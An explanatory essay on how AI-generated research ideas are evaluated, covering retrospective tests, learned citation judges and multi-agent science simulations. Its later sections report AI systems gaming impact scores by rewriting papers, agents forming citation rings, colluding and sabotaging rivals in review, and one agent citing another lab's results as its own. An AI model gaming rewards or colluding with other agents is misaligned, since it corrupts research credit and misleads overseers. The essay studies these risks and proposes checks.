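A retrospective test gives an AI system only the literature up to a certain date and compares its output with what happened next. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 ideas in AI, half after searching papers from before June 2023 and half without searching. A program then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for similar work. Each paper's score was based 60% on citations and 40% on publication at a leading conference. An idea received the highest score of any paper it closely matched, or 0 if it matched none.

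On the retrospective test, the ideas based on a search scored 0.297 on average and the others 0.119. An AI judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on a search, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on the retrospective test, with a correlation of −0.29. Training a generator to score well with such a judge could therefore lead it away from ideas that researchers go on to pursue.

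The test has its own weaknesses. The language model's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so it could have included some of the papers the model was supposed to predict. The median score for the ideas based on a search was 0.403, and a matching paper earns 0.4 for its conference alone, so citations added almost nothing to a typical successful score. Jiang also accepts that the test favours conformity. It would have scored Bell's theorem 0 in 1964, because hardly anyone published similar work in the next 30 months.

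*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts rather than ideas. AI models receive a fixed collection of older papers and have no internet access. In one task, a model picks which of four new papers from the same conference will have the most citations. Letting models examine the collection with software tools raised accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points. On a harder task, predicting which of four award levels a new paper had reached, the best model was right only 33.6% of the time. The test can be repeated as new papers appear, which helps rule out the possibility that models are recalling outcomes from their training data. So far its citation counts cover less than a year, and Ye and colleagues warn that these counts may under-represent work whose influence builds slowly.

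### Merit or fashion

Tong and colleagues tested whether their judge had learned more than which authors and topics are popular. In one test, each of 541 pairs contained two papers from the same computer science professor, in the same narrow field and within three months of each other. In another, each of 245 pairs contained two papers with similar titles and abstracts. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so famous names and broad topics cannot explain everything the judge learned.

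As further evidence, the larger judge trained only on computer science improved by 6.5 points on physics papers, where knowing the fashions of computer science should help little. Training the same model on all fields instead improved it by 16.8 points on those papers. The larger gain may come from knowledge particular to physics, including its fashions, or from having almost ten times as many training pairs.

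The fully trained judge also predicted which of two papers would get more online attention, with 86.3% accuracy. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that its predictions extend to other measures of impact. The result also suggests that the judge can predict which papers will be talked about, and these may or may not be good science. The judge reads only titles and abstracts, so it cannot check a proof or detect a flawed experiment. In a published example of its reasoning, it weighs the papers' dates, the breadth of their topics and their likely "citation momentum".

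### Pushing the score up

A model that predicts citations well for existing papers may do worse on ideas written to score highly on it. Suppose its errors vary as much as the ideas' true values do, and both follow a bell curve. If the model is used to pick the highest-scoring of many ideas, about half of that idea's lead over the average score will be error. Training a generator on these scores makes the problem worse, because the generator learns to produce ideas the model overrates.

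Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *APRES* how far a paper's predicted impact can rise without new research. They had a language model search for review questions whose answers predicted a paper's citations after a year, counting only citations that seriously engaged with the paper. A second model then rewrote papers to raise their predicted impact. They told it to leave the findings alone, and the software blocked changes to results tables. The predicted score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers and by 2.98 for papers that reviewers had clearly rejected.

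Some of this was real improvement, since at least two of three human readers preferred the new version for 79% of the papers. Clearer writing helps other researchers use a result, but it does not make the result more important. An AI research agent with this score as its reward could earn more by polishing its prose than by running a better experiment. Zhao and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and expect both people and AI systems to game any such measure.

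Predictions from the best set of questions were off by 1.92 citations on average, compared with 5.3 for predicting the average count for every paper. But Zhao and colleagues measured that accuracy on papers that nobody had rewritten to score well.

Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues both used other language models to evaluate the generated ideas, and neither group carried any of them out. Tong's three evaluators judged 84.4% of pairs of real papers correctly, but they may be less accurate on ideas from a generator trained for a similar contest. Researchers could test the ideas directly by running experiments on a random sample from before and after training, without knowing which ideas were which. This could show within months whether training produces more ideas that work, but not whether other researchers would later build on them.

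### When AI agents cite one another

If AI agents publish for one another, they could also supply the citations. *AI-Driven Automation Can Become the Foundation of Next-Era Science of Science Research* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents write abstracts, review them and cite the accepted ones. Human papers start with their existing citations, but the agents' papers can gain citations only from agents. If a developer used these citations as rewards, the agents would be rewarding one another.

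Suppose 100 agents each write one paper a round and cite ten papers from the round before. If they spread their citations evenly, each paper gets ten. If ten of the agents instead agree to cite one another, each gives nine citations to the group and one to an outsider. While the other 90 keep citing evenly, each paper from the group gets about 18 citations and every other paper gets about nine. Training that compares each agent's reward with the average would then reinforce the agreement, although nobody's research had improved.

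Published simulations have mostly tracked citations without rewarding agents for them, but they show what happens when other agents' opinions decide who can continue. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues simulated more than 40,000 researchers in 61 separate worlds. The agents chose real papers to submit as their own, reviewed one another's submissions and applied for grants. University researchers who ran out of money had to leave.

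Agents that moved into distant topics had 29.8% of their papers accepted, compared with 39.2% for those that stayed with familiar ones. After ten years, 41.1% of the first group were still active, compared with about 53% of the second. Agents that tried new topics close to their own expertise had nearly as high an acceptance rate as those that stayed with familiar topics, and more citation impact. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues doubled the number of papers each project could submit. Accepted output rose by 63% to 69%, which would have looked like success to a developer tracking only accepted papers. But with a fixed supply of grants, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%.

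These agents did no research, so the simulation shows how language models react to real abstracts and to rules about money, but not whether the distant topics deserved more support.

Agents that review their rivals also have a reason to cheat. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) finds that collusion and sabotage reinforce each other when review scores decide who gets access. Assigning reviewers at random offers some protection in a large community. For a member of a ten-agent ring, the chance that a random reviewer is an ally is 18% in a pool of 50 but less than 0.1% in a pool of 10,000. Letting reviewers bid for papers removes that protection, because allies can ask for each other's work. Language-model agents also sabotaged each other along group lines, which a model based only on their payoffs did not predict.

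### Checks that the agents do not control

A community of AI agents needs some evidence that doesn't depend on its members agreeing with one another. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) had agents review one another's findings from cancer data, but relied on human experts to rate the results and called laboratory tests indispensable.

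Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, built checks into a working community of about ten thousand agents. Lead agents compete for computing time by submitting proposals to a panel of three AI judges, and a human sets the topics and the total budget. Some agents specialise in trying to refute other agents' results. They compete for the same computing time and never exchange messages with the agents they check. A laboratory receives funding for its proposal before anyone knows the result, so a failed replication does not reduce that funding.

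The human asked the community to find better ways of training language models. One laboratory reported a small benefit from building a model from a smaller, already trained one instead of starting from scratch. A second laboratory with no stake in that result rebuilt the experiment and counted the computing used to train the smaller model. It found a larger benefit, reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree, so the human has invited proposals to settle the dispute. A citation reward could have kept crediting the first paper while the question was still open.

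Replication does not catch every kind of false credit. In one project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. The numbers were real, so repeating the experiment would have confirmed them. Catching the mistake required a reliable record of who had run each experiment.

Telling AI agents to behave well may not be enough either. Asaria and colleagues cite a study of simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between AI agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions alone did not reliably reduce it. This suggests that developers of a research community should block payments for suspicious citations or unverified results, rather than only telling agents not to seek them.

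Replication checks work best where experiments are quick. Agents can train two language models and compare them within a single project, and a payer can withhold credit until another laboratory has repeated the comparison. If an agent claims that a theorem will matter to engineers in thirty years, there is no experiment to repeat, so the agent's reward would still depend on the panel's opinions.
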